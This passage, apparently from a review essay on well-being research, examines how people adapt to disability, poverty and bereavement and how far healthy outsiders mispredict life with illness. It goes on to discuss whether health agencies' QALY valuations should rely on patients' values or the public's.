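Some conditions present from birth seem to be exceptions to the average loss. Adults with spina bifida, in which the spine does not form properly, and adults with cerebral palsy reported about the same well-being as other people in several of the studies that Hiller reviewed. Hiller suggests that they built their identities and preferences around the condition, whereas someone who becomes disabled at 40 already has plans that may depend on being able to walk. In a 2025 summary for the Blog of the APA, *How Disability Affects Well-being*, Hiller adds that well-being typically drops sharply in the first years after people acquire a disability, then partly recovers. This is closer to what Oswald and Powdthavee found than to what Lucas found.

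### Poverty

People seem to adapt even less to poverty. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used answers from almost 54,000 people living in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the poorer they were, and hardly recovered while they stayed poor. Clark and colleagues looked for a cause of becoming poor that might explain why people did not adapt, and found none.

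In an earlier version of the research, which covered 42,500 people, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2013) reported that people who had been poor were less satisfied with life even after they had escaped poverty. People who had been poor for several years in a row were also less satisfied than people who had been poor for the same number of years with breaks in between.

This is hard to reconcile with the belief, common among Cheek and Shafir's participants, that hardship toughens people. If it did, we would expect a third consecutive year of poverty to be easier than the first. The German data don't support the belief, but they don't refute it outright either, because they measure overall life satisfaction and not how upset a poor person is by a broken heater.

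Clark and colleagues did not ask anyone for a prediction, so their results also can't show whether outsiders exaggerate the misery of poverty. The women in Texas could have been wrong about how much mood differs between rich and poor even if poverty does permanent harm.

People may find it hard to adapt to poverty because, unlike the loss of a leg, it keeps creating new problems, such as next month's rent. Germany has a relatively generous welfare state, and people in poorer countries may face worse shortages, so assuming that they adapt more easily would be unwise.

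### Bereavement

The evidence on losing a spouse is more hopeful. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, followed more than 24,000 people over 15 years to see how marriage and its end affected their life satisfaction. On average, people reacted to these events and then moved back towards their earlier level. Widows and widowers came within about 0.15 points of it on a scale from 0 to 10, but took around seven years to do so.

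The economists Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer later analyzed the German panel and found a faster recovery. In the first year after a spouse's death, people were 1.24 points less satisfied than they had been several years before it. The difference was 0.48 points in the second year and 0.20 in the third, and it had almost disappeared by the fourth.

People's satisfaction had already fallen by 0.45 points in the year before the death, when many of them were presumably caring for a dying husband or wife. By the third year after the death, the average widow was more satisfied than she had been in the year before it, so a study that began shortly before the death might wrongly conclude that bereavement improves people's lives.

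Individuals also differed greatly around the average for every event that Lucas and colleagues studied. In Lucas's review, average satisfaction hardly changed in the long run after marriage, but about 30 per cent of people reported a lasting change of between half a point and one point, up or down, and another 32 per cent reported a larger one. If widows vary as much, many of them may never recover even if their average satisfaction recovers completely.

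Statistical choices matter for marital events too. Lucas's review lists divorce among the events that leave a lasting loss. But in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2007), Clark, Diener and colleagues, including Lucas, used twenty years of the same German data and could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt to divorce completely. This doesn't show that adaptation is complete, because a small lasting loss might have gone undetected.

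### Forecasts checked against outcomes

These results don't show what people expected. Comparing expectations with experience requires a forecast and a later report from the same person about a real misfortune, and the German panel contains both. Each year from 1991 to 2004, participants rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 and predicted how they would feel in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, compared the forecasts people made in their first interview after an event with their actual satisfaction about five years later.

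Neither question mentioned the event, which partly answers Levine and colleagues' objection that researchers create forecasting errors by drawing attention to what they ask about. However, the forecasters were not outsiders. A woman whose husband had died in the spring, for example, already knew what her first months without him were like.

The table shows changes from people's own level of satisfaction, or of predicted satisfaction, more than three years before the event. Odermatt and Stutzer calculated the errors before rounding.

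| Change in life satisfaction (0 to 10) | First year, reported | Five years on, forecast | Five years on, reported | Error in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | 0.02 | −0.63 |
| Unemployment | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

People expected to recover from misfortunes, but not as much as they did. Widows and widowers foresaw about half of their recovery, and newly disabled people a little under half. Newlyweds made the opposite mistake, expecting too much of their initial happiness to last. The errors for disability and marriage were only weakly significant, so the evidence is stronger for bereavement and unemployment. People made no consistent error after separation or divorce.

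People who were already becoming gloomy may have been more likely to lose their jobs, so Odermatt and Stutzer looked separately at 358 people who lost theirs because their workplace closed, which had little to do with their outlook. These workers' forecasts were even more pessimistic, falling short by 0.49 points.

People might also have been too pessimistic because they did not expect their circumstances to improve, but those whose circumstances stayed the same underestimated their satisfaction too. A widow who expects to stay alone and then remarries has misjudged her marriage prospects rather than her ability to adapt. People who were still widowed five years later had underestimated their satisfaction by 0.63 points, as much as the whole group had, and those who remained disabled had underestimated theirs by 0.32. Most of them seem to have coped with the same circumstances better than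 they expected.

The satisfaction of the long-term unemployed, by contrast, did not recover while they were out of work. If anything, they had been too optimistic, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Like the research on poverty, this suggests that immune neglect does little to explain people's predictions about hardships to which they don't adapt, because there is no recovery for them to overlook.

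Two features of the survey may have exaggerated the errors. People gave their forecast straight after rating their present lives, so some may have picked a similar number. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who had just separated were 0.60 points below their usual level and correctly predicted that they would be back to it in five years. A widow may also feel disloyal telling an interviewer, a few months after the funeral, that she expects to be happy again, so her forecast could be bleaker than her real expectation.

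Odermatt and Stutzer also tested for recalibration by comparing people's ratings of a year at the time with their ratings of the same year one year later. The two ratings matched on average after bereavement and unemployment, so a gradual change in standards is unlikely to explain the prediction errors in those cases. The test was inconclusive for disability because the people with the necessary data showed no recovery to explain.

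*After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2011) gives the figures for the new amputees and colostomy patients who made the opposite error and expected too much improvement. The 37 amputees in the analysis answered questions about six weeks after surgery and again about three months later.

| Amputees' average score (out of 100) | At first | Forecast for three months later | Reported three months later |
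|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 56.2 | 63.4 | 56.1 |
| Physical functioning | 53.0 | 65.5 | 54.2 |
| General health | 41.4 | 50.0 | 35.0 |

The colostomy patients' well-being rose by about four points in the first month, but they had predicted a rise of about ten. Afterwards they remembered a rise of about nine, so many of them never found out that their prediction was wrong.

Peeters and colleagues suggest that new patients think about the future differently from healthy people. A healthy person imagining a colostomy compares it with normal bowel function and sees a loss, while a patient who has just come home from hospital with one compares next month with this month and expects to keep getting better. Patients may also have done much of their adapting before the first questionnaire arrived. Amputees often have diabetes or diseased blood vessels too, and may have thought about the wound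 healing and forgotten the underlying illness. Four of the amputees in the study needed another amputation before the second survey and had to be left out.

Recalibration could also explain the result. A patient fresh from surgery may call her health fairly good because she is comparing it with the week before. Three months later, she may judge that same state of health by the standards of her old life. Peeters and colleagues could not rule this out, and with so few patients they could not show how common the error is.

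The difference in timing may explain why these patients were too hopeful and the disabled people in the German panel were too gloomy. Patients may expect too much from the next three months and too little from the next five years. This is only a guess, because the two groups also had different conditions and answered different questions. Testing it would require asking the same patients for both forecasts.

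The two sets of studies show that even people living through a misfortune mispredict their own lives, and that the direction of the error can change once the misfortune has happened. Neither set asked people for a forecast beforehand, so they don't measure how wrong the same people would have been as outsiders.

### Exaggerating a loss and inventing one

Outsiders can exaggerate a loss that is nonetheless real. Testing for exaggeration means comparing their predictions with what happens, while testing for a loss means comparing life after the event with life before it. The healthy people in the study by Lacey and colleagues, for example, seem to have been right that lung disease lowers quality of life, even though they exaggerated how much.

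The panel studies bear mainly on the second claim. They contradict it for disability and poverty, at least on life satisfaction. For bereavement, the claim may be true of the average person after several years, but it is plainly false of the first year. The studies provide much less evidence on how far outsiders exaggerate, because almost none of them collected outsiders' predictions.

Hiller shows how the two claims get confused in a dispute about compensation. The legal scholars Samuel Bagenstos and Margo Schlanger (2007) argued that courts should not award accident victims damages for lost happiness, because people who become disabled typically lose little or no happiness permanently. Much of their evidence showed that disabled people live decent lives, which doesn't establish that they lost little happiness. A man whose satisfaction falls from 6 to 5 out of 7 has lost some, even though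 his life is still decent. One survey they cited found that disabled people were more than four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied with their lives.

Oswald and Powdthavee also propose that judges setting damages estimate the initial fall in well-being and then allow for the part that will fade. By their estimates, moderate disability lowers satisfaction by about 0.4 points at first and 0.2 points after three years. A judge who assumed no adaptation would compensate the victim for twice the later loss, and one who assumed complete adaptation would not compensate for it at all.

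## Experiments that try to correct outsiders' predictions

Several researchers have tested explanations of the gap between outsiders' and insiders' ratings by trying to correct the error each explanation proposes. If healthy people underrate life with paraplegia because they forget that paraplegics still watch films and see friends, a reminder should raise their ratings, and any gap that remains must have another cause.

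If ratings don't rise, the explanation may be wrong, or the reminder may have been too weak to correct the error. If ratings do rise, participants may have pictured the condition more accurately, but they may also have guessed that the researchers hoped for higher ratings. A higher rating is more accurate only if it comes closer to how insiders feel, and many of these experiments included no insiders.

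### Shifting attention

Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2001), in *Do Nonpatients Underestimate the Quality of Life Associated with Chronic Health Conditions*, tested whether the focusing illusion causes the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings. They asked members of the public to rate the quality of life of someone with paraplegia, partial blindness or a leg amputated below the knee. Participants also considered how the condition would affect many areas of life, which should have reminded them of what would stay the same. Across three experiments and ten versions of the questionnaire, this exercise raised ratings significantly only once, and only slightly. With so many comparisons, that one result could easily be luck. Ubel and colleagues concluded that they could not show the focusing illusion contributes much to the gap.

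A similar exercise, the diary of an ordinary day, had moderated football fans' forecasts. In the doctoral thesis *Predicting the Impact of Health States on Well-being*, which includes experiments with the psychologist Peter Ayton, Walsh (2009) suggests why the exercise might not work for illness. A lost game doesn't change a fan's classes, but people can easily imagine a disability spoiling many of their activities. When Walsh asked people to consider eight areas of life with multiple sclerosis, they expected travel and exercise to be much worse, but reading and television to be about the same. The exercise may therefore have drawn as much attention to losses as to what would stay the same. If so, its failure is weaker evidence against the focusing illusion than it seems.

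Such exercises would have to correct a large error. The Happier Lives Institute reports that in a study by Walsh and Ayton, people with asthma, diabetes, epilepsy, haemophilia or kidney disease rated their happiness at 5.9 out of 9 on average. Healthy people rated their own at 6.3, but predicted only 3.9 for people with one of these conditions. Neither a version of the football diary nor a list of areas of life raised their predictions.

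Walsh had more success with a different exercise. Before predicting how happy they would be after a year with multiple sclerosis, people predicted how trustworthy, boring, independent, self-centred, friendly, annoying, sociable and spiteful they would be. Some answered on an ordinary scale, and others rated how they would compare with now.

| Prediction for a year with multiple sclerosis | No exercise first | Exercise first |
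|---|---|---|
| *Exercise about feelings and traits* | | |
| Happiness compared with now (1 to 9, 5 = same) | 2.61 | 3.86 |
| Quality of life compared with now (0 to 100, 50 = same) | 26.4 | 37.4 |
| Happiness, ordinary scale (1 to 9) | 3.51 | 4.19 |
| Quality of life, ordinary scale (0 to 100) | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| *Exercise about areas of life* | | |
| Happiness compared with now (1 to 9, 5 = same) | 2.52 | 2.65 |

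The exercise about feelings roughly halved the loss people predicted on the scales that asked for a comparison with the present, but its effect on the ordinary scales was smaller and not statistically significant. Walsh concludes that the focusing illusion is a plausible explanation after all, because people apparently realized that illness would not make them less trustworthy or friendly.

Walsh also offers another explanation, similar to Levine and colleagues' objection to forecasting studies. People who have already said they would be less independent may feel less need to express that loss again when asked about happiness. Their answers would then change without any change in how they pictured the illness. Because Walsh had no happiness ratings from people with multiple sclerosis, the experiments cannot show how much of the remaining predicted loss was an error.

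Outsiders may also think of the worst-off patients when they imagine an illness. To discourage this, Walsh gave people a short lesson on averages and extremes, using ratings of a film, a restaurant and a television programme, and asked where the happiest and unhappiest tenth of patients would fall. Among the 103 people who made predictions before and after the lesson, the average prediction for patients with multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease or Crohn's disease rose from 4.07 to 4.44 out of 9, but the average for people like themselves fell from 7.03 to 6.43. The lesson seems to have pushed all their answers towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because its main example was a film with an average rating of 5 out of 9. Such a shift would make predictions about patients less gloomy even if people understood the illnesses no better.

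Imagining the illness from a greater distance did not help much either. Walasek, Brown and Ovens (2019), in *Subjective well-being and valuation of future health states*, asked people how various health problems would affect their own life satisfaction now, their own in their late sixties, or an average person's. Imagining themselves in their late sixties made people's forecasts about four percentage points less gloomy, while imagining someone else made no significant difference. On average, people expected the worst level of mental health on the questionnaire to lower satisfaction by 71 per cent, whereas in an earlier analysis of the British Household Panel Survey, the loss was 14.5 per cent.

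The fivefold difference probably exaggerates the error. Participants saw all the levels of a problem on one screen, and Lacey and colleagues found that people rate conditions further apart when they see several together. The panel analysis also estimated the effects of different health problems jointly, while Walasek and colleagues estimated each separately. Still, participants correctly expected severe mental illness to lower satisfaction more than severe pain or physical limitations, which is evidence against the suspicion that outsiders underrate mental illness.

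### Thinking about adaptation

Reminding people that they can adapt seems to work better than reminding them of the rest of life, at least for predictions of quality of life. In one exercise in *Disability and Sunshine*, Ubel, Jepson and Loewenstein (2005) asked people to think about an upsetting event in their own past and how their feelings about it had changed over time. People then gave higher ratings to life with paraplegia. Exercises that countered the focusing illusion by reminding people of the rest of life had little effect. Ubel and colleagues concluded that failing to foresee adaptation was the more convincing explanation of the gap between outsiders' predictions and patients' own ratings.

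That conclusion fits immune neglect, but participants can also guess from the exercise what answer the researchers expect. Someone who has just described getting over a divorce may feel inconsistent calling paraplegia unbearable. A divorce is also a poor model for a permanent disability, so the comparison could make people too optimistic.

Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005), in *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, tested how a similar exercise affected valuations. They asked 359 people to make person trade-offs, which ask how many people in one group a programme would have to save to be as worthwhile as one that saves a given number in another group. Some participants compared saving healthy people with saving patients who already had paraplegia, and others compared saving healthy people with saving patients who would become paraplegic. Half of the participants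 making each comparison first considered their own ability to adapt to bad events in general and to paraplegia.

The exercise raised the value people placed on saving either kind of patient, although the increase was only just statistically significant. It also brought the values for existing and new paraplegia to within 2 per cent of each other. That makes sense if people were thinking about adaptation, because both patients would then face similar lives after the first few years. But a person trade-off also reflects views about fairness, so thinking about how well people cope may instead have made participants less willing to rank one life below another.

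In a larger study, however, the adaptation exercise did not change how 1,117 Americans valued four chronic conditions (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2008, *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations*). People who thought a condition would become less upsetting over time did value it more highly. Damschroder and colleagues speculate that thinking about adaptation changes what people expect an illness to feel like, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. If they are right, correcting people's forecasts may not narrow the gap in valuations.

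A simpler approach is to tell people that the patient has had time to adapt. As *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* points out, someone who reads a description of blindness may put a value on going blind rather than on being blind. Wittenberg (2007), in *Inability to Induce Adaptation in Utilities for Hypothetical Health States*, described an unnamed disease, at three levels of severity, to 355 adults. One group read that the disease had begun within the past week, another that it had begun six months earlier, and a third read nothing about when it began. All three groups valued the disease using the standard gamble, which offers a cure at a risk of death.

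| Average value (0 to 1) | Began within the past week | Began six months ago | Time not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Severe | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The time of onset made no significant difference. Participants may have ignored it or not known that people adapt. Some may also have thought six months was too short to make much difference, though the healthy people questioned by Riis and colleagues were far too pessimistic even about someone who had been on dialysis for at least a year. Wittenberg excluded 140 of the 355 participants, most of them because their answers were inconsistent, illogical or all the same, so the averages describe only people who could manage a difficult task.

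### Asking someone who knows

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert has proposed that people ask someone who is living through an event instead of trying to imagine it. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date with a particular man. According to Walsh, women who knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him predicted more accurately than women who had seen his profile and photograph. Yet 75 per cent of participants thought the profile and photograph would be more useful.

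Other people's reports can include things we fail to imagine. In an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, which Walsh also describes, people received a prize and then did a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was mispredicted how they would feel afterwards, perhaps because they imagined winning it but not doing the task. Others knew nothing about the prize but saw how an earlier participant had felt, and they predicted accurately.

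A doctor can hardly tell someone how happy other patients are without naming the disease, so Walsh tested how people use such reports alongside a description of the illness. In the first experiment, 591 people imagined a doctor telling them they were ill and predicted their happiness a year later. One group read about kidney failure and dialysis. A second group read only that ten people who had lived with the condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 out of 9 on average, the real average from an earlier sample of kidney patients. A third group read both.

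| Information provided | Predicted happiness (1 to 9) | Shortfall from patients' 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 3.83 | 2.67 |
| Description and patients' average | 4.36 | 2.14 |
| Patients' average only | 5.69 | 0.81 |

Learning how happy dialysis patients were on average moved people's forecasts of their own happiness on dialysis about 70 per cent closer to that average. When people also read a description of dialysis, learning the average closed only a fifth of the gap. Even without the description, people still expected to be less happy than the patients were.

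In another experiment, Walsh invented a disease called piciloma so that nobody would already know anything about it. People read that its patients had an average happiness of 3, 5 or 7. Without a description of the disease, their average forecasts were 3.95, 4.78 and 5.85 respectively. Raising the reported average by four points therefore raised the forecasts by 1.9 points, about half as much as if people had simply adopted the reported figure. When people also read about piciloma's headaches and shivers, their forecasts rose by only 0.8 points, about a fifth of the four-point difference. This proportion was similar in the kidney experiment.

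A cheerful person may reasonably expect to be happier than the average patient, and a gloomy person less happy. But these adjustments should roughly cancel out across a large group unless the group differs from the patients in some relevant way. People also didn't seem worried about small samples, since they gave the average no more weight when told it came from 1,000 patients instead of ten.

People also follow reports that are wrong. Walsh told another group that kidney patients' average happiness was 2.5, a made-up figure. Those who also read a description of dialysis predicted happiness of 3.36, lower than the 3.83 predicted by people in the first experiment who read only the description. Patients' reports can therefore correct a forecast only if they are accurate.

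### When one insider is a poor guide

An insider's report can also be accurate and still mislead someone whose experience will turn out differently. Suppose patients' happiness varies around its average with a standard deviation of s, and a new patient's happiness will vary in the same way. Suppose also that healthy people's imagined forecasts all fall b points below the patients' average. The average squared errors are then:

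- Imagination: b² + s²
- One patient's report: 2s²
- The average of n patients' reports: s² + s²/n

The error for one report contains s² twice because the patient who gives it and the person who relies on it may both differ from the average. One report is therefore more accurate than imagination only when b is larger than s.

In the kidney experiment, imagination was too gloomy by about 2.7 points on average (b). If patients' happiness varies about as much as that of Walsh's participants, s is about 1.6. A prediction based on imagination would then be off by about 3.1 points, one based on a single patient's report by 2.3, and one based on the average of ten reports by 1.7. But if imagination were only one point too gloomy on average, a prediction based on it would be off by about 1.9 points, which is less than the error from using a single patient's report.

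Relying on one patient's report is especially risky when patients' lives turn out very differently. In the survey of locked-in patients, the 47 happy people had a median rating of +3 and the 18 unhappy people had a median of −4. If everyone had given their group's median, the standard deviation (s) would have been about 3.1 on the eleven-point scale. A newly paralysed person who spoke to one of the happy patients might expect to be content, and one who spoke to an unhappy patient might despair, but neither would learn how much patients vary.

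The insider may also differ from the person asking in ways that affect how well people adapt. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed people with permanent and reversible colostomies for six months, beginning a week after surgery. They expected the permanent patients to adapt better, and the Happier Lives Institute reports that the reversible patients were less satisfied with life. Someone facing a permanent colostomy who asks a patient awaiting a reversal may therefore get too bleak an answer. By the same calculation as before, if b is 2.7 and s is 1.6, one report loses its advantage over imagination once the average happiness of patients like the insider differs from that of patients like the asker by more than about 2.2 points.

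*Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) argues that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend, so an insider may not need to be someone close or similar to the person asking. For an illness, it probably matters more that the insider has the same condition, at a similar severity and with similar prospects. Walsh found that people with one chronic condition predicted the effects of other conditions less gloomily than healthy people did, but still too gloomily.

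### What remains of the gap

A gap can remain after an exercise for reasons other than a difference in values. People in the kidney experiment who read both the description and the patients' average still predicted 2.14 points less happiness than patients reported. They were predicting happiness, not saying how much it mattered to them, so the remaining gap probably reflects doubt that the average applied to them, a mistaken picture of dialysis or a different use of the scale. The half-point improvement is therefore a poor measure of the size of their original error.

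Valuations are harder to interpret because differences in values can affect them directly. Valuations also seem to depend on how people expect an illness to feel, although the 2008 study by Damschroder and colleagues might suggest otherwise. *Sick but satisfied* reports that people's choices changed when the description of an illness included how satisfied the patient was. When patients were satisfied with their life or health, people were more likely to prefer a longer life in poor health to a shorter one in full health. When patients were dissatisfied with their health, people were more likely to prefer the shorter life, except when the illness involved extreme pain, perhaps because they already assumed that anyone in such pain would be dissatisfied.

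So forecasts seem to affect what people would give up to avoid an illness, but an exercise about adaptation may be too weak to change their minds. A statement that the patient is satisfied is also easier to accept in an imaginary case than in real life. Someone who has just learned that she needs dialysis may believe that other patients are fairly happy and still doubt that she will be.

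## What insiders would give up to be well, and whose values health agencies use

A patient can feel cheerful on most days and still want very much to be cured. Health economists measure the strength of that wish with the time trade-off. An interviewer describes ten more years of life with a condition, followed by death, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer then lengthens or shortens the healthy life until the person finds the two options equally attractive. Someone who would accept as few as 8 healthy years values life with the condition at 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8, and someone who would accept as few as 5 values it at 0.5.

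Health agencies use these values to compare treatments as different as hip replacements and cancer drugs. They multiply the years a patient lives by the value of the patient's health during those years to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years at 0.8 make 8 QALYs. A drug that restored full health for those ten years would raise the total to 10, a gain of 2. If it cost £40,000 more than the existing treatment, the agency would be paying £20,000 per QALY, which it could compare with the price per QALY of other treatments.

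According to Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, this arithmetic requires a scale on which being dead counts as 0, perfect health counts as 1, and equal steps have equal value. Raising someone's health from 0.2 to 0.4 for a year must therefore count as much as raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 for a year. Economists often allow values below 0 because some people regard very bad health as worse than being dead.

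Patients in clinical trials rarely trade years of life themselves. They usually fill in a short questionnaire, such as the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version offers three answers to each question, giving 243 possible combinations, and a newer version offers five, giving 3,125. In a separate survey, other people value some of these combinations, often by time trade-off. Researchers then estimate values for the rest to produce a value set, which converts any combination of answers into a number. Patients' answers may therefore be scored using the general public's values.

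### How much insiders would give up

The amount of life insiders would give up to be well can look surprisingly large given their moods. Sackett and Torrance's dialysis patients valued life on dialysis at 0.56, which corresponds to giving up more than four years in every ten to be well. Yet Riis and colleagues found that dialysis patients' average mood was only 0.13 below that of healthy people, or about 3 per cent of the length of the mood scale. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies questioned different patients almost thirty years apart and the mood scale has no point for death. Even so, it is hard to believe that patients would give up so many years only for better moods.

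The patients with spinal cord injuries whom Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout studied would have given up about three years in ten, even after going home.

Smith and colleagues also used the time trade-off in their colostomy survey. Former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and their values were close to the public's. If having lived both with and without a colostomy makes former patients the best judges, their answers weaken the case that experience vindicates current patients. But former patients may have misremembered how they felt, in which case having experienced both did not make them better judges.

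The economist Paul Dolan, in *Thinking about it*, investigated why people would often give up many years of life to be rid of conditions to which their feelings seem largely to adapt. In surveys of 1,173 people in the United States, the number of years people would give up was related to how often they had negative thoughts about their health and how intense those thoughts were. Dolan concluded that the proposed ways of valuing health may all fail to capture such thoughts very well.

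An average mood rating could easily hide thoughts of dying. Suppose a woman with heart disease is awake for 16 hours a day, in a slightly pleasant mood for 15 of them and terrified of dying for one. That hour lowers her daily average by only 0.19 on the mood scale that Riis and colleagues used. A study of 49 patients could well miss a difference of that size, but she might gladly give up a year or two of life to be free of the fear. The survey doesn't show that such thoughts make people willing to give up more years, though, because severe illness could cause both.

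### Patients' and the public's trades compared

Peeters and Stiggelbout excluded studies that obtained their values indirectly, from questionnaires. The 30 studies they included provided 40 comparisons. Patients' values were higher by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small difference by the usual convention.

In the time trade-off results, patients would give up about six months less out of ten years to be well than other people would. The difference was about ten weeks when both groups valued the same written description, and almost two and a half years in the three comparisons where patients valued their own health. With the standard gamble, the two groups' answers barely differed.

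An agency that surveyed patients instead of the public, but kept the written descriptions, might therefore see little change in its values. The values would probably change much more if it asked patients about their own lives. Debates about whose values to use often combine these two changes, but an agency could switch to patients without asking them about their own lives.

The choice of method adds uncertainty. In *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, Balázs and Brodszky (2026) reviewed comparisons of the time trade-off with other measures of the value of health. The average differences were small, but results varied widely between studies, and Balázs and Brodszky could not tell whether the method, the questionnaire or the setting was responsible.

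### Why a contented patient might pay for a cure

The simplest explanation is that people care about more than how they feel. A violinist with a damaged hand may enjoy her days and still want to play again. If she were willing to give up two years of life for that, her choice would reflect a considered value, and her good mood would be no reason to overrule it.

*Sick but satisfied* provides some evidence that people do value health in this way. Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya asked 645 people in the UK to choose between five years with a serious health problem and three years in full health, both followed by death. Among those told they would be unable to walk but highly satisfied with their lives, 53 per cent chose the three healthy years. Among those told they would be in extreme pain but highly satisfied, 71 per cent did. Many may not have believed they would be satisfied, and most had no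 trouble walking, so the result does not show what insiders value. But it suggests that correcting outsiders' forecasts would not remove all of their wish to avoid disability.

A patient may also want a cure because she overestimates how much happier it would make her. In the study by Riis and colleagues, dialysis patients thought their average mood would have been 0.46 higher without kidney disease, but healthy people's average mood was only 0.13 higher than theirs. Transplant patients made the same kind of mistake about their quality of life. A trade based on such a forecast is a poor guide to the patient's interests, even though she is an insider.

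The question can also affect the answer. In a time trade-off, patients have to think about their illness and about being rid of it, which can produce the focusing illusion. A man who rarely thinks about his diabetes on a working day has to weigh it against his remaining years, and may give it more importance than it has in his life. Dolan's finding about negative thoughts is therefore ambiguous. Patients who often think about their health may suffer more as a result, or their illness may come to mind more readily when an interviewer asks about it.

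The time trade-off also takes years from the end of life, and people may value those years less than earlier ones. Suppose a woman values each year 5 per cent less than the one before it. If she accepts 8 healthy years in place of 10 with her condition, a year with the condition is worth 0.84 of a healthy year to her, but the interviewer will record 0.80. Other considerations raise the recorded value. For example, some of de Wit's patients wanted to see their grandchildren grow up.

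Even preferences between a colostomy and death depend on how researchers ask. Witteman, Ubel and colleagues (2010), in *Colostomy is better than death*, note that most people say they would rather have a colostomy than die. But people can contradict this preference by choosing a treatment with an extra 4 per cent chance of death over one with a 4 per cent chance of a colostomy.

Researchers could partly separate these explanations by following the same patients through a kidney transplant. Before the operation, patients would record their moods and say how many years of life they would give up to be well and how happy they expected to be afterwards. A year after the operation, they would record their moods again and say how many years they would give up to avoid returning to dialysis. If they felt little better than before but would still give up as many years, a forecasting error could not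 explain their later answers. They might still misremember life on dialysis, so it would help to show them the moods they recorded at the time.

### The case for the public's values

In a publicly funded health service, the public pays for everyone's treatment, and any member of the public may fall ill. Asking them to value illnesses is like asking customers what insurance they want before they know which misfortunes they will suffer. This is a reasonable argument for letting the public set priorities, but their mistakes still matter, because a customer who insures her house against the wrong risks is badly served even if she chose the policy herself.

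Agencies also have a practical reason to use the public's values. They have to compare patients with asthma, depression and failing kidneys, most of whom know only their own illness. If each group values its own condition, an agency can't tell whether one group's higher ratings reflect better lives or a different standard. Members of the public at least judge every condition on the same scale, though Lacey and colleagues found that their ratings of a condition also change with the other conditions they see.

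Stolk and van Nooten (2005), in *Values for Resource Allocation Should Expose the Adaptation Process, Not the Outcome*, also argue that patients' own standards are unstable. A patient with no hope of recovery may rate her health highly, then rate the same health lower once a treatment becomes available and she sees what she could regain. The agency would then get a different value depending on whether it asked her before or after she heard of the treatment. They also argue that a fair health service should count the opportunities patients lose, whether or not the loss makes them unhappy. Some people with bowel incontinence, for example, can stay continent by using enemas and following a strict diet. They may be as happy as anyone else, but this routine takes time and effort that healthy people can spend on other things.

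Their second argument is stronger, since healthy people's ratings are unstable too, but it doesn't by itself justify using the public's values. Someone imagining incontinence may give it a low value because she expects constant misery, without thinking of the hours a bowel routine takes. If lost opportunities are what matter, an agency could measure them directly by asking patients what their condition prevents them from doing and how long it takes to manage.

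### The case for patients' values

Patients know what their condition is like, and outsiders often misjudge it. If the public undervalues life with paraplegia because it doesn't foresee that people adapt, an agency that relies on the public's values will repeat the mistake in every decision about paraplegia.

Patients usually give their own conditions higher values than the public does. We would expect the opposite if they had a strong motive to exaggerate how bad their illness is so that its treatment looks like better value.

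A more serious objection is that adaptation may hide a loss. In *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002) examined whether adaptation makes patients' ratings unsuitable for allocating health care. According to Brazier's *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation* (2005), they considered eight explanations for patients' higher values, and thought that some supported using those values and others counted against it. The table lists six of these explanations, with examples added.

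| Element of adaptation | Example | Effect on the case for patients' values |
|---|---|---|
| Better skills | A blind man learns to find his way around a city with a cane | Supports it |
| Different activities | A runner who loses a leg takes up swimming | Supports it |
| Different goals | An injured dancer comes to care more about teaching | Supports it |
| Denial | A man with failing lungs insists that he is only unfit | Weakens it |
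| Forgotten health | A woman in pain for twenty years no longer remembers life without it | Weakens it |
| Lowered expectations | A patient stops hoping to leave the house and so is no longer disappointed | Weakens it |

The first group of changes makes life with the condition better, so a higher rating is accurate. A swimmer with one leg, for example, has a sport to enjoy. The second group may raise the rating while giving the patient only some peace of mind. Menzel and colleagues nevertheless found a strong case for using patients' values, since patients know more accurately what living in a condition is like. In Brazier's summary, they also distinguished a patient's assessment of her own life, which is best left to her, from a social valuation, which might exclude benefits that come from something like denial.

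That distinction is hard to apply to real ratings. Suppose the public values a condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8. An agency might settle on 0.7 if it knew that half of the difference came from new skills and half from forgetting what health is like, but nobody can tell from a patient's 0.8 how much each contributed. Some elements are also hard to tell apart. The dancer who now prefers teaching has changed her goals, but a friend might say that she lowered her expectations, and both could be true.

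Menzel and colleagues concluded that agencies should rely neither on actual patients alone nor on people who only imagine being ill. They argued that even if the public should have the final word, it must first learn how patients value their lives and how adaptation has influenced those values. Brazier supports this approach but calls the methods for informing the public a major challenge.

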